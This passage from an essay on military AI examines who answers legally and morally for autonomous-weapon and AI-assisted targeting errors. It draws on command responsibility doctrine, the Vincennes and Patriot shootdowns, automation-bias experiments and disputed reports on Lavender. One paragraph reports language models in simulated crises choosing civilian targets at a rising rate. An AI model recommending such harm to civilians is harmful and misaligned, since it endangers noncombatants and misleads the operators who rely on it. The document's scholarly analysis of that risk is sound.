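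Command responsibility also requires that somebody has committed a crime. The relevant war crime, killing people who have surrendered, requires intent, which a machine cannot have. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the physical act is enough. If a soldier kills prisoners while insane, the soldier has an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killing can still be guilty. Spadaro thinks the comparison fails because excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form criminal intent.

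A simpler objection applies if the software misclassified the column. A human pilot who honestly mistook those soldiers for fighters would have committed no war crime, so his commander would have had no crime to prevent or punish. Convicting the commander for the same mistake by a drone would make the law harsher merely because there was no human pilot.

Prosecutors must also show that the commander knew or should have known about the crime. Human subordinates often give some warning before committing crimes, for instance by beating prisoners or boasting about their plans. A drone, however, might work perfectly for months and then fail the first time someone tries to surrender. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack technical expertise. Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept this as an excuse, because they think a reasonable commander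 learns what the weapon can and cannot do, checks its reports before relying on them, and installs updates that would help it tell civilian targets from military ones. If the drone had attacked surrendering people during an exercise, the commander would be on notice. But a target report sent a fraction of a second before firing would come too late to be a warning.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, who also write about cyber weapons, identify a further problem, which they call temporal displacement. Someone authorises the weapon at one time and it attacks at another, so the commander can deny having known what it would do. It is tempting to reply that anyone who knows what a system is capable of should have known what it would do. But in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges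 held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Article 28 is broader, so the argument might succeed at the International Criminal Court, though it would get no help from Blaškić. (The paper is inconsistent about which problems existing law can solve, but this point about knowledge seems right.)

The delay can also count against the commander. Buchan and Tsagourias say that the duty to control a weapon continues after its launch. If the commander authorised the patrol on Monday, learned on Wednesday that the enemy was collapsing, and could still have recalled the drone before it bombed the column on Thursday, the delay gave the commander three days to learn more and act. The commander has a much better defence if the drone was out of contact. The court would then have to consider what the commander should have known on Monday and whether it was reasonable to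 launch a weapon that nobody could recall. Buchan and Tsagourias think a reasonable commander would not send a weapon somewhere it had not been tested or could not be controlled.

Finally, commanders must prevent crimes or punish them, and a drone cannot be punished. Spadaro argues that effective control is the ability to prevent crimes, repress them and refer them to the authorities, so a commander who cannot punish a drone does not have effective control over it. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, also denies that the doctrine can be applied to such weapons, and she has argued elsewhere that it would be unjust to convict commanders for the actions of weapons they can "neither predict nor punish". Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the judges in Bemba's case defined "repress" to include subduing and restraining, which a commander can do to a drone by grounding it and having its software repaired.

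Spadaro's argument from punishment seems too strong. If a soldier kills prisoners and then dies in the same battle, the commander can't punish him either, but the soldier was still a subordinate. Grounding every drone of the same type might prevent more deaths than imprisoning one soldier, but it would not condemn anyone for the deaths that have already happened, which is part of what a criminal trial is for.

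The lack of a crime is more serious, and I doubt that a court could get around it without changing the law.

Spadaro opposes such a change. It would mean convicting people for negligence simply because they were supposed to be in control, which would violate the principle that nobody should be punished without fault.

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate law from morality. The philosophers who extend the doctrine, such as Himmelreich and Schulzke, are mainly asking who is morally responsible. Schulzke (2013) argues that a military hierarchy limits what each member may decide and distributes responsibility among its levels, so the creators of a weapon working within it and the weapon's civilian and military superiors remain responsible. Someone can believe that and still agree with Spadaro that no court should convict the commander of the drone's "crime". Oimann and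 Salatino (2025) find the extension plausible in theory but urge caution in practice, partly because experiments suggest that people who give orders through a hierarchy feel less responsible for the results.

Buchan and Tsagourias think a programmer could also count as a commander in very exceptional cases, where the programmer is outside the chain of command but shares effective control with the commander, for instance by fixing in advance how the weapon will respond to each situation. They exclude manufacturers and the officials who approve a weapon for use, so even this broad reading of the doctrine would not cover a procurement official who bought a drone without testing whether it could recognise a surrender.

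### When people operate the weapon

Nobody disputes that command responsibility applies between people. If an operator deliberately sends a drone to kill prisoners and the commander knowingly does nothing, the commander can be guilty. But the commander is guilty only if the operator committed a crime, and an operator who did not intend or foresee the killing committed none. Using an autonomous weapon can therefore prevent both from being convicted, because whatever keeps the operator from having a guilty mind also clears the commander.

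Spadaro thinks this protection weakens after the first malfunction. Once a drone has bombed one surrendering column, the operator and the commander are both on notice. The commander may have to ground the drone until it is fixed, and if they keep using it in the same way, the next killing may be a crime. Even then, a conviction could be hard to get. If a defendant did not aim to cause a result, the International Criminal Court generally requires proof that they were virtually certain it would happen. If the drone mistakes one surrendering group in twenty for fighters, nobody is virtually certain that it will bomb the next one. Some war crimes have a lower threshold, because those that Protocol I defines as "wilful" include reckless acts, according to the ICRC's commentary.

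The doctrine is still useful as a description of a commander's job. Spadaro derives from it that commanders should make sure operators know how the weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. Commanders should also understand the weapon well enough to judge whether a particular use is lawful, set limits on where and when it operates, and obtain reports on its attacks.

The law of war separately requires people who plan attacks to take precautions for civilians. Spadaro notes that breaching this rule is not in itself an international crime, though the state may be held responsible. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* likewise warns against confusing a commander's duties with the narrower grounds for criminal conviction.

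Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the gap in accountability is less troubling than it sounds. No crime occurs when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle that he honestly believes is an enemy tank. Heller argues that the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would leave fewer deaths for which no one is accountable.

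In a 2025 reply, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo objects that nobody can make this comparison properly. There are no good statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets, and a weapon's accuracy in tests may not predict its performance in a new war. Many states admit that training a system to recognise people who are surrendering is difficult. People and machines also now select targets together, so it is often impossible to determine whether human or machine error caused a death.

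Bo also asks why we should accept the existing gap. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The commander relied on the intelligence, and the person who prepared the target felt pressure to give a low casualty estimate. When software is added, everyone involved can also blame the software.

Heller is right that it would be unfair to demand a culprit for every mistake by a machine when we don't demand one for every mistake by a soldier. But that is no reason to leave the law as it is for either. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that people knowingly took. Courts could then convict a commander who had read that the drone could not recognise a surrender and launched it anyway. The commander would be guilty of his own reckless act, so courts would not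 need to pretend that the drone was a subordinate.

Even then, the law may not be able to treat an attack that results from a system failure as the act of the user or commander. Bo attributes this doubt to Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*

### The captain who was asleep

The US Navy's tradition is much harsher. Under its regulations, the captain's responsibility for the ship is "absolute", and delegating a task does not reduce it. Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, calls this the responsibility of command, to distinguish it from the criminal doctrine of command responsibility.

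On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. While the captain slept, the officer on watch misjudged the other ship and failed to manoeuvre as the rules required or call the captain as Navy procedures required. The Navy removed the captain from command and brought court-martial charges against him, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their substance. It also removed commanders at three levels above him.

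A removal of this kind is an administrative measure, which the Navy usually describes as a "loss of confidence". It doesn't require proof of a crime, or even proof that the captain could have prevented the accident. In Hart's terms, the captain is liable because of his role responsibility, whether or not he is blameworthy.

Pyle thinks the captain should be just as responsible if an automated system had been steering the ship and had made the same mistake. She reasons that the Navy already makes captains answer for officers who disobey them, and that a machine at least stays within its programming. She considers the objection that captains train their officers and set the tone on board, but may have almost no influence over software that someone else wrote. Her claim that machines are more predictable also seems doubtful for the kind of learning system that worried Matthias. She allows that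 a captain who advised against using the system, but whose superiors insisted on it, may bear less of the responsibility or share it with them.

She is more cautious about criminal punishment. The Navy has had little success prosecuting captains for what their subordinates did, because a bad outcome does not prove that the captain's oversight was inadequate. She expects that prosecutors will likewise need more evidence against a commander than a machine's mistake.

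The usual defence of ending a blameless captain's career, which may seem unfair, is that command is a position of trust rather than a possession, and that crews need to know their captain will answer for whatever happens to them. This is a reasonable defence of removing a captain, but not of imprisoning one. The defence is strongest if the Navy also finds out what went wrong. According to Pyle, the crew of the *Fitzgerald* and the staffs above them were carrying out orders, often over the protests of the leaders who later lost their posts. Removing those leaders did not show whether the orders were sensible.

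### What happened after three mistaken strikes

Armies have not applied anything like the Navy's rule to strikes that kill foreign civilians. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building the Taliban had seized. The gunship's targeting system had pointed to an open field, so the crew chose the hospital because the building roughly matched a description of the target. The crew had no list of protected sites on board. Its headquarters had one and received the coordinates shortly before the attack, but nobody there noticed that they were the hospital's.

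In April 2016 US Central Command announced that 16 service members, including a general, had faced administrative or disciplinary measures over an attack on a hospital, such as reprimands and removal from command. It found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but it prosecuted nobody because they had not intended to hit a hospital.

The Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, led to no punishment. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what a person already believes.

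On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars carrying staff of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven people. The charity had cleared its route with the Israeli military, but the officers responsible thought the cars were carrying Hamas gunmen. Four days later the military dismissed two officers, a colonel and a major, and reprimanded three more senior commanders, including the head of its Southern Command.

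There was little basis for applying command responsibility in any of these cases, because the investigators attributed all three strikes to mistaken identity. On their findings, the crews had committed no intentional crime for which a superior could answer. That left discipline, and its severity did not correspond to the number of people killed. It may have mattered that six of the seven people killed in Gaza were foreigners whose governments demanded an explanation, but three cases are too few to show this.

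After the *Fitzgerald* collision killed seven American sailors, the Navy removed the captain, who had been asleep, and commanders at three levels above him, but nobody in the chain of command lost a post after the drone strike that killed ten Afghan civilians. This fits Walzer's complaint that armies enforce an officer's responsibilities up and down the hierarchy much better than responsibilities to outsiders. The technology does not explain the difference, because the Pentagon could remove a commander for loss of confidence after a drone strike as easily as after a collision, without proving a crime or deciding whether a machine can be a subordinate.

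## Operators: what supervising a machine leaves a person able to answer for

The officer on watch aboard the *Fitzgerald* had to judge for herself where the other ship was going. The operator of an automated weapon or targeting system often has the narrower job of watching what the system does and either approving it or stepping in. This leaves the operator fewer ways to do something wrong, but also fewer chances to notice a problem.

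### From acting to approving

Engineers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies this division to weapons that find and classify targets automatically but leave a person some say over the attack. A rifleman performs all four stages, while the operator of such a weapon may be left only with choosing an action, using information the system has gathered and analysed.

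This reduces the operator's control. He can accept or reject each target, but he doesn't choose which targets come up or how fast. If the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it, an operator who looks away for a minute has in effect approved whatever it attacks in that minute. Douer and Meyer also mention "double binds", in which people must prevent bad outcomes but lack the authority to do so, which casts doubt on any supposed power to refuse.

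The operator also knows less than a rifleman, who can see a man raise his hands. An operator may see only a symbol, a label or a score, and has to decide whether to look for the evidence behind it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes systems that give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield from systems that suggest what to do. With the second kind, the operator starts from the system's suggestion instead of forming a judgment first.

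A model's recommendations can get worse as a crisis goes on. Drinkall had three language models, which newer ones have since replaced, choose actions in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, and the average civilian toll of their choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An operator who found the first few recommendations sound and then checked less carefully would have done so as the civilian toll was rising.

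An operator may also have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that an American corps using the Maven system needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over two thousand support staff. Many of those staff presumably never looked at a target file, but the ones who did could have caught mistakes.

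The best-known danger in this work is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so operators may be least prepared for a mistake when a system has been reliable.

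### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, decided to shoot the plane down about seven minutes after his ship detected it. All 290 people on board died.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the most advanced air-defence system of its day, which combined radar with computers and displays. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what Aegis had recorded. The plane had climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. The only identification signal Aegis itself had received from the plane was the correct one for that flight.

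The crew, however, believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake began when a sailor checked the plane's identification signal with a separate device. He had left the device set to the range of the airfield, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. One officer suggested the plane might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the label.

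Another sailor then reported repeatedly, eventually shouting, that the plane was descending, although his own readout showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats also had a readout in front of him, but he passed the reports on without looking at it. He later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." A medical team attributed the sailor's error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a scenario misread evidence that contradicts it.

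Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, partly blames the computer for the false report. Rogers asked about the plane using a tracking number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, which was descending towards its carrier. He got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. If Cox is right, the false report was partly a design failure, because the system could reassign a number while people were still using it for another aircraft.

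The large screens in front of the captain could not show a plane's altitude in real time, so he had to read a small console or ask someone. He usually asked, because his operators were better trained to read the console. He had less than a minute to make the final decision, during a gunfight, with one gun jammed and the ship turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks.

On the *Vincennes*, a sailor, not the Aegis system, misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew then trusted each other's reports over the numbers on their screens. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The investigation therefore supports neither of two opposite accounts given by writers on military AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable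 Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and that automation bias was a primary cause of the deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output, which would be closer to algorithm aversion.

There is a clearer case of deference to a machine that day, but it happened on another ship. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS *Sides* saw that the plane was climbing and gave off no fighter's radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his. (He was also not the one under attack, which may have made it easier to think clearly.)

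Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the first leaks from the inquiry put the blame on the operators and cleared Aegis. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, then issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false reports without checking them. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for attacking ships and letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody on the ship would be disciplined, but that the Navy would change its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

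Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a plane at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

Even if Crowe was right about that, the officer Crist censured had a duty to pass on accurate information, and he had about a minute and forty seconds in which he could have checked the altitude on his own console. He is answerable for not looking, though fear, noise and trust in colleagues he knew to be reliable greatly reduce his blame. Whoever designed the large screens without a live altitude reading had far more time to think. Crowe asked for a new display that would show whether a plane was ascending or descending. This was a sensible remedy, but it is not enough to say that the system "performed as designed", since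 the design was part of what went wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The army routinely defaulted to the automated settings, which made the failures more likely.

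The Patriot operators had less information than the crew of the *Vincennes*. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little training in spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The board's list of causes included the Patriot's broad criteria for classifying something as a missile, the rules of engagement and the crew's training.

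An operator in that position has hardly any evidence that the machine is wrong. He could ask whether a missile is likely to come from that direction, but if he waits and the missile is real, he and the people beside him may die. If he follows his training and the screen, it is hard to see what he should have done differently. The people who wrote the classification criteria, decided what the training would cover and sent the battery into action without its communications had time to think, and more control over whether it would fire at a friendly plane.

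I would not attribute the first shootdown mainly to the operators' automation bias. By the second shootdown, the army knew that a Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Such a warning gives commanders a reason to change the settings, as a first malfunction does in the law of command responsibility, but the next operator still has no more time and no better radar picture.

### How often people give way

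Nobody investigates the occasions when deferring to a machine worked, so historical cases can't show how often operators defer. Researchers can measure this rate in experiments, although most experiments test civilians on simplified tasks.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, framed their task as a drone war and reminded participants beforehand that a mistake might kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that it was agreeing or disagreeing at random.

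In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their answers in 67.3 percent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. They usually changed the decision to kill as well. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no detectable difference, and participants changed their answers about two-thirds of the time even when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

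It is reasonable to change an uncertain answer when a competent adviser disagrees. The participants were unsure of themselves, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than they were. But they had seen no evidence that it was better, because nobody told them which answers were right. A real operator who never learns what happened after a strike is in much the same position, and could keep trusting a bad system for a long time without being especially careless.

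Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. The first idea may not be enough, because their participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to the robot.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice in most rounds, from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

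Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed an algorithm depended on what they already knew about AI. The chance of switching after its advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. A short course for operators that covers what a system can do, but little about how it fails, might therefore do more harm than good. But the advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake, and these figures are clearer evidence of influence than of bias.

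### What the studies of cadets add

Both experiments used members of the public, and soldiers might behave differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university.

This time the researchers separated good switches from bad ones, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. In rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill at the task.

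The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), whether it was a person or an algorithm. A good operator should take testing into account, but doing so makes the operator depend on an honest description of it. If a procurement official or a company calls a poorly tested system well tested, careful operators will trust it more.

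The study can't show that military training explains the difference. The cadets already knew more about AI, the public had taken the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets were also future officers taking a 12-minute survey, without enemy fire or a commander waiting for the next target. Still, the result counts against the assumption that anyone who supervises a machine will end up deferring to it. If training can halve the error rate, a commander who puts untrained people at the console has more to answer for.

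Cadets were easier to sway on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers.

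Thirty of the 62 changed their answers. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. The sample was small, and every group received advice, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their answers just from being asked to think again.

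Since human advice had the same effect, some of what people call automation bias may be the ordinary deference people show a colleague. The officer on the *Vincennes* deferred to people in much the same way. But the same software may advise every operator in a war, while a sailor advises only one ship, so the software's mistakes can be far more numerous and can all go in the same direction.

### Twenty seconds a target

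Operators need time to use their judgment. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about three and a half percentage points more likely to change their answer after an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft.

The most disputed claim about approval times concerns Lavender, software the Israeli military has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the system. The officers said that operators often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

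The Israeli military denied this. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. On their reading, the use of Lavender reflected human commanders' decision about how much confidence to require in an identification.

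If the officers' figures are right, one operator working without a break could approve 180 targets in an hour, and about 18 of them would be the wrong people. He could not find those 18 by checking that each target was a man. As with the lieutenant who had twenty seconds per target, most of the blame would belong to whoever set the pace.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision was the commanders' choice of how much doubt to accept. That would be a more ordinary military decision and easier to assign to a person. This account would also leave the operators with more responsibility than the first does. Both accounts could be true, because commanders could set both a low standard of confidence and a fast pace.

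The worry extends beyond Israel. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Losing skill and feeling distant

An operator may also lose the ability to judge without the system, or never gain it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In one, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The errors did not fade with practice, and they spread to ambiguous images. This suggests the participants had learned a wrong rule from the AI and were not just out of practice.

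These were short laboratory tasks, not years of military service, so they are only indirect evidence about loss of skill. But they raise a problem for any plan that relies on experienced operators to catch a system's mistakes. An analyst who learned from the software what a rocket store looks like may repeat its errors even when she is sincere and careful, so her agreement with it is not independent evidence. An army could reduce the problem by having operators regularly classify targets without the system and then telling them the right answers, though this takes time that the system was supposed to save.

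The engineer and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings has raised a different worry, that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting its user feel distant from the act and so less responsible for it. A user who clicks on an icon and watches it disappear may not feel that he has killed anyone. Crootof describes a similar effect, "moral offloading", in which delegating a hard decision to a machine eases an operator's qualms.

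Feeling distant from the people in a building does not excuse an operator who knows they are there and can decide whether to bomb it. He has the same knowledge and control whether the screen shows faces or dots. But an interface can also hide facts. If it shows a person carrying a child as a dot, the operator does not see the child and cannot take her into account. The interface has then limited what he knows as well as how he feels, and its designers bear some responsibility for that.

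Holbrook and colleagues found some evidence that people can still have moral qualms when they act through a screen. Their participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The experimenters had told them plainly what a mistake might do, and perhaps an interface could also show operators the possible consequences of a mistake.

Distance might even help operators a little, if they use the calm it gives them to check each target rather than to approve the next one. The crew of the *Vincennes* thought they were about to die, and their fear seems to have distorted what they saw. An operator on another continent has no such reason to panic, so he has less excuse for failing to read a number on his screen.

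### Measuring a person's share

If operators defer so readily, it would be useful to measure how much they contribute to what a system does. Douer and Meyer propose doing this with information theory. Their measure, which they call causal responsibility, is a person's share in determining the outcome, not how much that person is to blame for it.

The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the system's recommendation, to strike or not to strike, and let X be the operator's decision. If the decision alone determines whether a strike happens, the operator's share is

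share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the operator will decide. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The share is 0 if knowing the recommendation removes all the uncertainty, because the operator has then added nothing, and 1 if it removes none.

Suppose that the system recommends a strike in half of all cases and no strike in the other half. An operator who approves every recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation knows the decision. Now suppose that she departs from the recommendation 5 percent of the time, equally often in each direction. Her decisions are still evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

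H(X|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits.

Her share is therefore about 0.29. This may seem high given that she agrees with the system 95 percent of the time, but entropy gives more weight to a choice the less likely it is, and she rarely departs from the system.

The same formula gives some odd results for other operators:

| How the operator decides | Share |
|---|---|
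| Always follows the recommendation | 0 |
| Ignores it at random in 5 percent of cases | 0.29 |
| Corrects the system in exactly the 5 percent of cases where it is wrong | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

In the third row, the system's errors are again evenly split between strikes and non-strikes. The operator in that row prevents every mistake, yet gets the same score as the operator in the second row, who mostly adds mistakes. The coin-tosser gets the highest score without looking at any targets. The operator who always does the opposite of what the system recommends decides every outcome in an obvious sense, but she scores 0 because her action can be predicted perfectly from the recommendation. The measure captures how much influence an operator has independently of the system, not whether she uses that influence with care.

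The formula also needs some variety in the recommendations. If a system only ever recommends strikes and the operator approves them all, there is no uncertainty to divide up, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. It describes an average over many decisions and assumes stable conditions, so an investigator can't use it to determine how much one operator contributed to one strike.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from better or worse systems. The model predicted fairly well both how much people contributed and how much they thought they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it less than they should have and so contributed more than was optimal. A military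 operator like this could raise his measured responsibility by overruling correct warnings that a building was full of civilians.

A low score therefore isn't always a bad sign, because a good operator will rarely overrule a system that is much better than any human at the task. Douer and Meyer conclude that people in this position may contribute little even when they formally have a major role. But a low score is not an excuse either, since a lieutenant who had everything she needed to check her targets but approved them all unread would also score 0.

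The measure seems more useful for examining a job than for judging the person who holds it. Before a war, an army could give trained operators realistic recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and record their scores and how many of the errors they caught. If careful operators with the time and information they would have in combat still scored close to 0 and missed most of the errors, their commander would know that an operator's approval was no check on the system. The commander would then have to find another check or use the system only where its mistakes could not kill civilians.

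## How automation spreads responsibility and how it concentrates it

If an operator contributes little to a good system's decisions, other people must contribute the rest. Some work in the same command post. Others work for companies, have never seen a target file and may not know that their work went into a weapon. Automation involves these people in an attack. It also lets armies run command posts with fewer people, who can end up being held responsible for almost everything.

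### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson thought we should still look for responsible individuals, by asking what each official contributed and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats a member who objected like one who pushed the decision through.

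Targeting involved many people long before machine learning, and software adds more, which can make it harder to say who is responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing in 1996. Nissenbaum listed it with three other barriers to accountability: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

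Suppose the drone that bombed the surrendering column had learned to recognise soldiers from pictures the air force bought from a data supplier. The supplier delivered the 100,000 pictures of soldiers that the contract required, but hardly any showed people surrendering. An engineer assumed the pictures were representative. A second company supplied the general vision model that the software was built on, and a third fitted the software to the drone. A tester then confirmed that the system met the written requirements, which did not mention surrender.

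*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, lists the excuses that people involved with an automated system usually give. Designers say they only built an early framework, and data scientists say they only chose the best metric. Quality assurance staff say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, lawmakers point to the system's certificate, and operators say the system acted by itself.

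Many of these excuses are true, but whether a true excuse is a good one depends on the person's role. "It met the requirements" is a good answer from a junior tester whose job was to check the drone against a list, but a poor one from the official who wrote the list. Engineers are normally expected to know what a system has learned from, and this engineer would have needed only an afternoon to count the pictures of people with raised hands.

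Most of the new contributors are also outside the chain of command. A commander can order an analyst to look again, and the air force can discipline her if she refuses. Neither has that power over an employee of a data company, who may live in another country. The families of the dead soldiers might never learn that the company exists.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes AI as speeding up an old trend, in which artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles moved the people who use force further from the people it hurts. On this account the moral structure stays the same. That seems right about distance, but engineers now have more influence over the choice of target. The engineers who designed an artillery shell decided how it would fly, and gunners chose the target. Engineers who train a classifier partly decide who gets killed, even though they are just as far from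 the battlefield as weapon makers used to be.

### What a supplier owes

One of these outside contributors, the American company Anthropic, got into a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over Claude, its AI model, which the US military uses. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American company before. By mid-March Anthropic had sued, and the Pentagon was still using Claude while phasing it out over six months.

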